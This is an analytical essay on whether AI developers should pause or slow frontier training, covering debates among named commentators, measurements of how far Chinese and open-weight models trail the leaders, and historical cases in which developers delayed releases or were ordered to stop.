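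Irving denies that a promise to pause once others do is simply an easier thing to ask of companies, though it might seem even safer because it commits a company to nothing if nobody takes it up. To keep the promise, a company has to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence", which companies rarely do. When Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, for example, a rival that had promised to pause when Anthropic did would have had to decide whether the delay counted, given that research continued and simulations put the real loss at two or three days. Two companies that have each promised to follow the other may also both wait indefinitely.

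Irving's own proposal has the same difficulty, because before resuming training the lab must still judge whether others have followed. If one rival cancels a training run and another issues a supportive statement, a lab that is losing customers will be tempted to call that a refusal. But by then the lab has already stopped, so its rivals are responding to something they can partly check. The lab could make the judgement easier by publishing, before it stops, how long the trial will last and what it would count as following.

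### Keeping a lead for safety

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes a plan in which companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system as safe as possible. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up. Buterin argues that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic argument that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He judges both by a version of the golden rule, under which people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

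Buterin's charge is hard to answer until the last stage. A company following Plan C and a company that only wants to win would both train the strongest models they could, and their rivals would respond to that training whatever the motive. If several companies each believe they are the careful one, following Plan C would mean that all of them speed up. The two kinds of company differ in what they do at the end, which nobody can observe in advance.

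The final pause may also be short, because it can last only until the nearest developer outside the agreement catches up. That takes L/r months, where L is the lead over that developer and r is its speed. Plan C therefore depends heavily on who joins. The pause could last about a year by the AI Futures Project's estimates if China were the nearest outsider, but perhaps only a few months if a strong American company stayed out.

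Alexander replied that his first two choices are both agreements to pause. He accepted that the careful companies might fail to reach one, but denied that the better side should then surrender. Pace (2026) quotes his comparisons in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander would welcome a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

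Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first so that they can arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too.

These analogies differ in who is making the decision. Alexander imagines a participant with no power over its enemy, whereas Pace imagines a government that can stop both groups. Both could be right, because a state that can restrain every developer has little reason to exempt the careful ones, while a single company can't restrain its rivals. Alexander acknowledges that all his analogies are imperfect. The nuclear disarmament comparison is also imperfect because a country's warheads mostly threaten other people, but an AI system that its builder can't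 control threatens the builder as well. Falling behind is therefore a smaller loss than it would be in an arms race.

### Pacing the frontier

While writers and researchers argued over this, the companies were discussing a joint slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

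Amodei's main rivals agreed quickly. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Musk said he agreed too (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Such statements have some value if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's restraint depends on what it expects of its rivals. But posting agreement is easy and doesn't commit anyone to a speed.

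Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. A pause halts progress and then resumes it, possibly from a worse position, and Leicht considers this a blunder. Pacing means choosing to go faster while security and institutions are coping and slower when they aren't.

A company that slows down alone can lose as much ground as one that halts. If a leader works at half speed for a year and its follower doesn't slow down, the leader loses six months, the same as in a complete six-month halt. If nobody joins it, the company can speed up again more easily than after a halt, since its teams and chips never stopped. But rivals will find a slowdown harder to verify than a halt, because they would have to know how fast the company could have gone.

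*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the general call into an outline for legislation in November. Its five elements are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period, which an agency could lengthen. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

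Amodei thinks one company can influence the others by example, which he calls a Race to the Top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is one participant's account, and it concerns practices that help a company hire. A company that copied a pause would lose its position, so rivals copying a popular safety policy is weak evidence that they would copy a pause.

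Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. Since Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence of being first justifies the acceleration. Nobody has estimated how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling to second place.

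### Who gains when everyone slows down

A company leading a race has an obvious interest in slowing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is ahead, is preparing to go public and boasts of a $30 trillion potential market. He asks who should set the pace, and whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

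Followers have reason to distrust a slowdown that the leader proposes, even if it would make them safer too. If every developer drops to half speed, a follower four months behind needs eight months to reach the leader's present capability, and the leader has the better model to sell throughout. A complete joint halt would keep the leader in front for as long as it lasted.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the related accusation that the companies' warnings are marketing or a bid for rules that would shut out competitors. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This is good evidence that the fear is genuine, but it doesn't settle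 Karpf's question, because a sincere person can still propose rules that suit his own company.

Only some of the proposals would favor a leading company. A waiting period falls hardest on whoever has the most capable new model, so it would probably set a leader back more than a follower. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that compliance with a federal law shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm. A company seeking lenient rules would usually oppose both. By contrast, audits and outside evaluators are easier for a large company to pay for than a small one, and export controls hold back Chinese competitors in particular.

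A leading company could answer the charge more convincingly by letting others catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. Giving up its lead would be much better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay.

### Pausing first and then negotiating with China

Chinese developers have particular reason to see a joint slowdown as an attempt to freeze the race while Americans are ahead. Under Amodei's plan, China would coordinate on safety while the United States kept restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz, who supports the chip controls, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Buterin is more sympathetic to open-weight developers in China and elsewhere. He thinks it is natural to want such an important technology to be shared among all humanity instead of dominated by a small group in one country.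 If Chinese officials see American caution as a way to keep control, they will have less reason to reciprocate.

It is still hard to tell how China would respond if American companies stopped training. In November, Amodei applauded White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline helps two governments that are both worried about accidents, but it doesn't limit either side's training, and it gives little indication of what China would do.

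Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, writes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks American development should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless. It should then proceed as slowly as it can without losing to China, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down. Like Irving's proposal, this unilateral pause falls outside Alexander's definition of SURA, because it includes a plan for what happens if the race continues.

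A country can risk a longer trial than a company can, because its nearest rival is further behind. If China needed a year to catch up, as the group estimates, six months of failed talks would use up about half the American lead, however long that lead is. The loss could be greater, since a follower may catch up fastest at the start, when it has the most left to copy. China could try to prolong the negotiations while it caught up, so the American side would need a deadline. The American side would also have to judge from ambiguous behaviour whether China was really slowing down, a problem Irving identified for companies.

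Lifland accepts these drawbacks because he thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. The American lead is much shorter than the time he thinks is needed, so a domestic slowdown can't provide that time by itself. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that a domestic slowdown could be enough. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a year's lead wouldn't be enough for Plan C either, however well the careful companies used it.

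### Facts and values

Because Lifland and Amodei both want to avoid losing to China, much of their disagreement is about facts, above all how long alignment will take and whether China would respond to restraint. The dispute between Decker and the supporters of an early pause is also largely factual. Decker believes the danger is at least three years away, which may well justify saving the lead for later, but there would be little reason to save it if the danger were expected next year. All of these judgements depend partly on how far behind the followers are, which is the easiest of the disputed facts to measure today.

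Other people would still disagree if they knew all this. Some supporters of SURA think it is wrong in itself to build something that might kill everyone, even if a worse company would build it instead. Mowshowitz doesn't generally reason from fixed duties, but he finds this objection persuasive. Alexander judges a stop by its consequences, so how rivals behave can settle the question for him. Amodei cares greatly about stopping authoritarian states from building AI first, whereas Buterin worries about any small group deciding for everyone else.

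People also disagree about whether too much or too little caution would be worse. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from regulating AI too much minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. By contrast, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence.

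This disagreement rests on a prediction as well as on values. Someone who thinks never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction should still favour a pause that cuts the risk of extinction by five percentage points, unless it raises the chance of never building superintelligence by more than five. Grace thinks development would be unlikely to stay stopped for very long, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. wolajacy expects a pause to break the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restart, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress. If wolajacy is right, a company that paused alone might struggle to raise money while its rivals carried on. In a joint pause, every company would lose funding, so no competitor would gain much ground.

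## Measurements of how far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lead in time. They score the follower's best model on a set of tests, then find when a frontier model first reached that score. In April 2026, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

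### Turning scores into months

A single test makes a poor yardstick, because old models score close to zero on a hard one and new models score close to 100% on an easy one. CAISI and the research group Epoch AI therefore combine many tests, using item response theory. This method comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

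p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at that task half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch's scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

For each day since 2023, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. In data through December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

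These figures measure how long ago the frontier passed the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this from the time the follower still needs to reach the frontier's current level. Suppose the follower is D points behind, the frontier has been rising by g points a month, and the follower will rise by f points a month. The follower is D/g months behind by the first measure, but it needs D/f months to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if f equals g. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know D/f, but nearly every published estimate is D/g.

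Enough time has passed to check D/f directly for 2023. On Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026, the first model from another company to beat the original GPT-4 was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released eleven and a half months later. The first Chinese model to beat it, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, took 18 months. Epoch's earlier comparison put the Chinese lag at 14 months, but it used older scores and counted near-ties as level. So if OpenAI had stopped for six months when the pause letter appeared, and its followers had kept to their actual pace, none would have caught up with GPT-4 before OpenAI started again. The organisers were right about that, though the Chinese researchers who put their country's models two or three years behind were too pessimistic. Scores for models of that period are uncertain by about five points either way, so a rival may have matched GPT-4 somewhat sooner.

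### The lag in 2026

OpenAI no longer has a year's lead over every competitor. Most of the newer estimates concern open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. Epoch AI repeated its day-by-day comparison for them from January to May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested only hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can complete.

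| Follower | Lag | Date | What the lag compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 | General capability (ECI) |
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average | 2023 to October 2025 | General capability (ECI) |
| Open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | General capability (ECI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | about 8 months | May 2026 | Tests in five fields, some of them unpublished |
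| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks |
| Open-weight models (Mozilla) | about 4.4 months | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch's estimate of four months uses a generous rule. Epoch resampled its test results many times and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The open-weight models were also 8 ECI points behind on average, and the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, which implies a lag of nearly seven months. Four months is therefore probably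 a low estimate.

The choice of tests matters more. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro roughly matched models that were only two months old. The longer lag CAISI measured came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two that developers could not have practised on. V4 Pro scored 96% on a published mathematics contest, against 99% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

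Developers often tune models to well-known tests, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly because their developers do more of this tuning. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing results. Epoch's scores also imply nearly the same lag as CAISI's, placing V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out.

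It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking ability for open-weight models from most of 2025, and its newer figure is shorter. Epoch's average rose slightly, from three months to four. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that in each one, open models took half as long as before to match the era's first closed model. This is compatible with a steady average lag, because closed developers may also be releasing better models sooner.

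### Kimi K3 and the lead that disappeared

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that immediately took first place in a ranking for building websites. The next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

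scaling01 examined that list and found no test of long documents, hacking or serious mathematics, while vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary ECI score it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and the score Epoch later settled on falls in the same range. Raschka's method gives 95 days, counted from the day the weights became public. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it at least four months behind and guessed six.

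Hacking tests gave the followers their worst result. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so 20 times.

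So in the same month, a seller of website-building tools could reasonably have thought its lead was gone, while a government worried about cyberattacks could have thought it still had one. A single figure in months hides this difference, though it is a fair summary of general capability. The ECI is the strongest candidate for that summary because it draws on many tests and nobody sets their weights by hand.

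### A 2.7% gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". Its figures come from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes are used to give each model a chess-style rating. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%.

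The percentage means very little because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The 39-point difference is more informative because, on the chess scale, it implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is equivalent to about five months, much the same as the gap Epoch measures. Most users would barely notice a 39-point difference in conversation, but the gap in months is what matters for a pause, and it hadn't closed at all. The conversion is rough because the rating rises in jumps, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena ratings by adapting to the platform.

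### The gaps between American companies

A company that pauses alone has to worry first about its closest competitors. In March 2026, the top four companies on Arena, all American, were within 22 points of each other, or about three months at the same pace. That fits Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The leading company has also changed often. On Epoch AI's scores, Google took the lead in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI 23 days later. Anthropic then took it in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, 47 days after OpenAI had released the previous best model. With gaps that short, a six-month halt by the leading company would have outlasted its lead over at least one American rival, unless that rival slowed considerably.

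Behind the two leaders, a company's nationality is a poor guide to how close it is. The table shows each company's best model in Epoch's data as of mid-August 2026 and how far back the first model with an equal or higher score appeared.

| Company and model | ECI | First model to reach that score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |
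| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 4.9 months |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.9 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6.2 months |

Two Chinese companies were closer to the frontier than Meta or xAI. Google looks further behind than it was, because Flash is its line of smaller models and Google had not released a larger model since February.

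The decimals in these lag estimates don't mean much. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so the frontier rises in steps, and a tiny difference in score can move a follower from one step to another. Muse Spark 1.2 scored less than a tenth of a point above GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. If it had scored slightly below that model, its lag would have been 7.8 months.

Meta's case also shows that a lag measured between releases can be badly misleading. After Llama 4 in April 2025, the company added nothing better to Epoch's list for a year. By early April 2026, its best listed model was at a level the frontier had passed almost 19 months before. Then Meta released Muse Spark, and the lag fell to less than five months. Its engineers had evidently been catching up before the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag likewise grew from 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November to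 93 days on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

### What six months is worth

The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, it rises about 7 points in six months, which is close to the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro, the best model of December 2025, and Claude Fable 5, the best of June 2026.

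METR, a group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months. If a follower could handle an eight-hour job, a leader six months ahead could handle one of about 25 hours.

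That factor depends heavily on the doubling time. Using earlier METR data, Mozilla estimated doubling times of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed-model rate, six months of progress is a factor of only 2.1. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models now double every 3.6 months, in line with METR's newer figure, open models aren't gaining.

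The frontier also advances more each month than it used to. Before reasoning models, it rose by about 6 ECI points a year, so a developer that paused for six months in 2023 would have missed about 3 points of progress, less than half of what it would miss now. Mowshowitz similarly observes that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now".

### Models that nobody outside can test

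All these lags are measured between models that the public can use, and leading companies don't release everything they have. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for a restricted group in April 2026, but its staff had had access to a version of it since 24 February. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put it about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking. A comparison of public models at that time would have left out Anthropic's best model.

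scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so strong in July partly because American companies were holding back better models while the legal position on releasing them was unclear. Followers have unreleased models as well, but scaling01 thinks Chinese companies do less safety testing, which could hide up to another month of the real gap. If so, the public lag understates how far ahead the leaders are in their own laboratories. It could be accurate enough for the market, where customers can only buy what is on sale.

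Mythos Preview also allows a small test of the forward-looking measure. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview around 23 December, eight and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, although the backward-looking gap was only about five months. Claude Fable 5 scores about the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, and on Raschka's scale Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten Fable 5 by 4 November. That was just under seven months after the announcement, which is shorter than projected but still longer than the backward-looking gap. The comparison uses two different indexes, so the difference from the projection may not mean much.

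### Why followers keep up

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company makes a discovery and uses it to train a model that jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what the company did, rebuild it in their own models and close the gap. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind.

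If this account is right, a pause would shrink the leader's advantage most just after a breakthrough and least late in the cycle, when rivals have already rebuilt the main idea and have to find the next one themselves.

Sources disagree about how much distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, has helped narrow the gap. scaling01 notes that the term can also cover using the stronger model only to grade a weaker one's attempts. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed American official later told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. People familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a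 standard technique.

Few people deny that distillation happens. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced distillation efforts to Chinese laboratories, and Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled". But nobody has published a measurement of how large the effect is. scaling01 looked for a date when Chinese progress on the Artificial Analysis index sped up suspiciously and found one between August and October 2025, but doesn't consider it good evidence. Tuning to visible tests would produce the same pattern, and the ECI showed no such catch-up.

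Hacking is a better test because American companies put filters on their models to block help with cyberattacks. A developer that relied on copying those models' answers should therefore end up with a model weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fits it too. It was close to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on Z.ai's own coding tests, but it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on AISI's simulated networks.

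Tuning to coding tests could also explain that, however. The hacking gap has also been shrinking on AISI's figures, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models are an estimated 5.7 months behind, close to their general lag. If filters stop followers from copying this skill, followers must be acquiring much of it through their own work. This evidence doesn't establish that distillation is the main cause, though it would be surprising if its effect were small for every company accused.

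### Chips

A follower's own work depends on computing power, and the Chinese companies have had much less of it. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times as high. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 was released. GPT-4, from 2023, probably took more than three times as much computing as Kimi K2.5 and scores about 22 points lower.

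Better methods, whether home-grown or borrowed, have evidently made up for a large shortage of chips. Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a lead, either. Epoch's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4 is over seven times its figure for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored about three points lower.

A chip shortage still slows a follower down in ways that scores don't measure. Developers need chips to test new ideas as well as to train the final model, so a company short of them can copy a proven method more easily than it can find a new one. Chips also limit how many copies of a model a company can run and how fast, which matters if AI systems are doing the research. scaling01 gives this as a reason to think the measured gap understates the real one.

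Chinese companies have partly worked around the limit on running models by making them cheap to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far. The limit on size may be harder to work around. Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model of its time, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but several American companies were already working on models of around 10 trillion.

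During a pause, export controls that keep the best chips out of China would therefore slow Chinese developers most after they ran out of things to copy. The controls would not slow an American rival, which can buy the same chips as the company that paused.

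## Cases in which a developer waited or was stopped

No frontier developer has stopped training for six months. Several have held back a finished model, lost permission to sell one, or halted part of their training for days or weeks. Each case can serve as a rough natural experiment, in which one developer stops something and its rivals carry on. The comparison works best when the developer stopped for reasons unrelated to how well it was doing. Government orders come closer to meeting this condition than voluntary pauses, because a company can choose to pause when waiting would do it little harm.

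| Case | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | Public release | About 22 months, to March 2023 | Research |
| Anthropic's first Claude | Public release | About a year, to March 2023 | Research, including on safety |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Access in one country | About four weeks in 2023 | Sales elsewhere, research |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customer access | 19 days in June 2026 | Sales of older models |
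| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Wide release | About two weeks from 26 June 2026 | Use by approved partners |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Sales |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Sales |
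| Anthropic, winter 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Smaller research projects, sales |

### Two chatbots held back before ChatGPT

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but let outsiders try only a few restricted versions. In December 2022, after ChatGPT had become popular, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that a wrong answer carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, CNBC reported. By then, two of the engineers behind LaMDA had left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI.

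ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, running on a small version of LaMDA. Google eventually caught up in capability, and in November 2025 it briefly had the best model on Epoch AI's scores, but it still had fewer users. That autumn OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, Bard's successor. Weekly use is the stricter measure, so the real gap was wider than 150 million.

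Google's caution may not explain the whole gap, because an earlier launch might have gone badly. When Google first advertised Bard, the chatbot made a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google also never stopped its research, so the case is evidence about delaying a release but provides little evidence about halting training.

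Anthropic made a similar choice for a different reason. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, as it explained a year later in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It began selling Claude in March 2023, once the gap between the model and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and the first Claude is probably the clearest example. Mowshowitz is less impressed with the company's overall record, and says it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

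Anthropic's restraint didn't keep chatbots off the market, because OpenAI released one within months and became the household name. But the delay evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from selling to companies. In July 2026, 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which the payments company Ramp based on its customers' spending records. Four years of other decisions separate the delay from these figures, so they are weak evidence that waiting was harmless. They do suggest that a developer who misses the first wave of customers can recover.

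### Italy without ChatGPT

Nine days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it on 28 April 2023, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The ban is unusually useful for economic research because it was sudden and covered only one country. At least three papers have used it to study programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects.

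*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France after Italy banned ChatGPT, mainly by counting how often they published new versions of their software. Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians turned to tools for getting around internet blocks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on experienced developers' total output and only small losses on routine work such as debugging. For two working days, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce any output, and the effect then shrank. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the whole ban and estimated that the productivity of open-source developers in Italy fell by 6.4%, then returned to its earlier level.

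Papers disagree about whether the ban raised or lowered output, which suggests that programmers didn't yet depend much on ChatGPT. They would probably notice a ban more today, when AI writes a large share of the code at many companies.

None of the three measured whether customers left OpenAI, which matters more to whether a pause lets competitors gain ground. Italians had few alternatives, since Google hadn't launched Bard in Italy and Microsoft's chatbot ran on OpenAI's own GPT-4. A developer can leave a market for four weeks and keep its customers if it has no strong competitors there, but by 2026 there were strong competitors.

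### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. It did not open that class of model to the public until 9 June, when it released Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The company had other models good enough to sell, and it did not visibly suffer from keeping its best one off the market for two months. Its revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, according to its stock market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

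On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic immediately block Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, Oninvest reported. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Media reports cited by Fortune (2026) traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. The researchers had found that rephrasing a question could get Fable 5 to give out information about software vulnerabilities, and their finding reached the White House.

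The department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) counts 19 days during which the model was unavailable. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's smaller models remained available throughout.

Anthropic didn't choose the date, so this is the cleanest of the 2026 cases. It also has the best data on customers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. The table gives some companies' weekly shares of that traffic, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Fable 5 was available for only part of the second week.

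| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
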